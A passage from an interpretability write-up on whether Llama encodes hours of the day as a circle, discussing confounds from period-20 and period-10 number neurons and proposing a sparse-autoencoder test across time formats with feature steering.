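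The hours were written as numbers, which complicates this result in a way that doesn't apply to weekdays. One of the decimal waves that Llama uses for numbers has a period of 20, so it has the same value at 00:00 and 20:00, whereas a daily wave has nearly the same value at 00:00 and 23:00. Over 24 hours, the period-20 wave still looks very much like a daily wave, with a periodic fit between 0.83 and 0.97, depending on its phase. A circle fitted to the hours might therefore partly reflect how the model represents the numbers from 0 to 23. Comparing "14:00" with "two in the afternoon" would help, since a true code for the hour should give both the same phase.

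Ranking neurons by their fit to a daily wave would miss some that help the model give the right time in the clock task. One of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified at layer 18 has a period of ten, so it responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Another multiplies two signals, one of which is active whenever the starting hour is a multiple of five. Neither neuron follows a 24-hour cycle.

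No one seems to have published a test of whether SAE features in a language model follow a 24-hour clock. The nearest example is the autoencoder trained on network traffic, whose features peaked at different hours because people do different things at those hours. A researcher could already run a proper test by combining 24 hours with seven days, writing the times in several formats, and looking for groups of features whose joint activity follows the hour on every day and in every format. The researcher could then change those features on the prompts that end in "at around" and check whether the model's predicted hour moves by the amount their phases imply.
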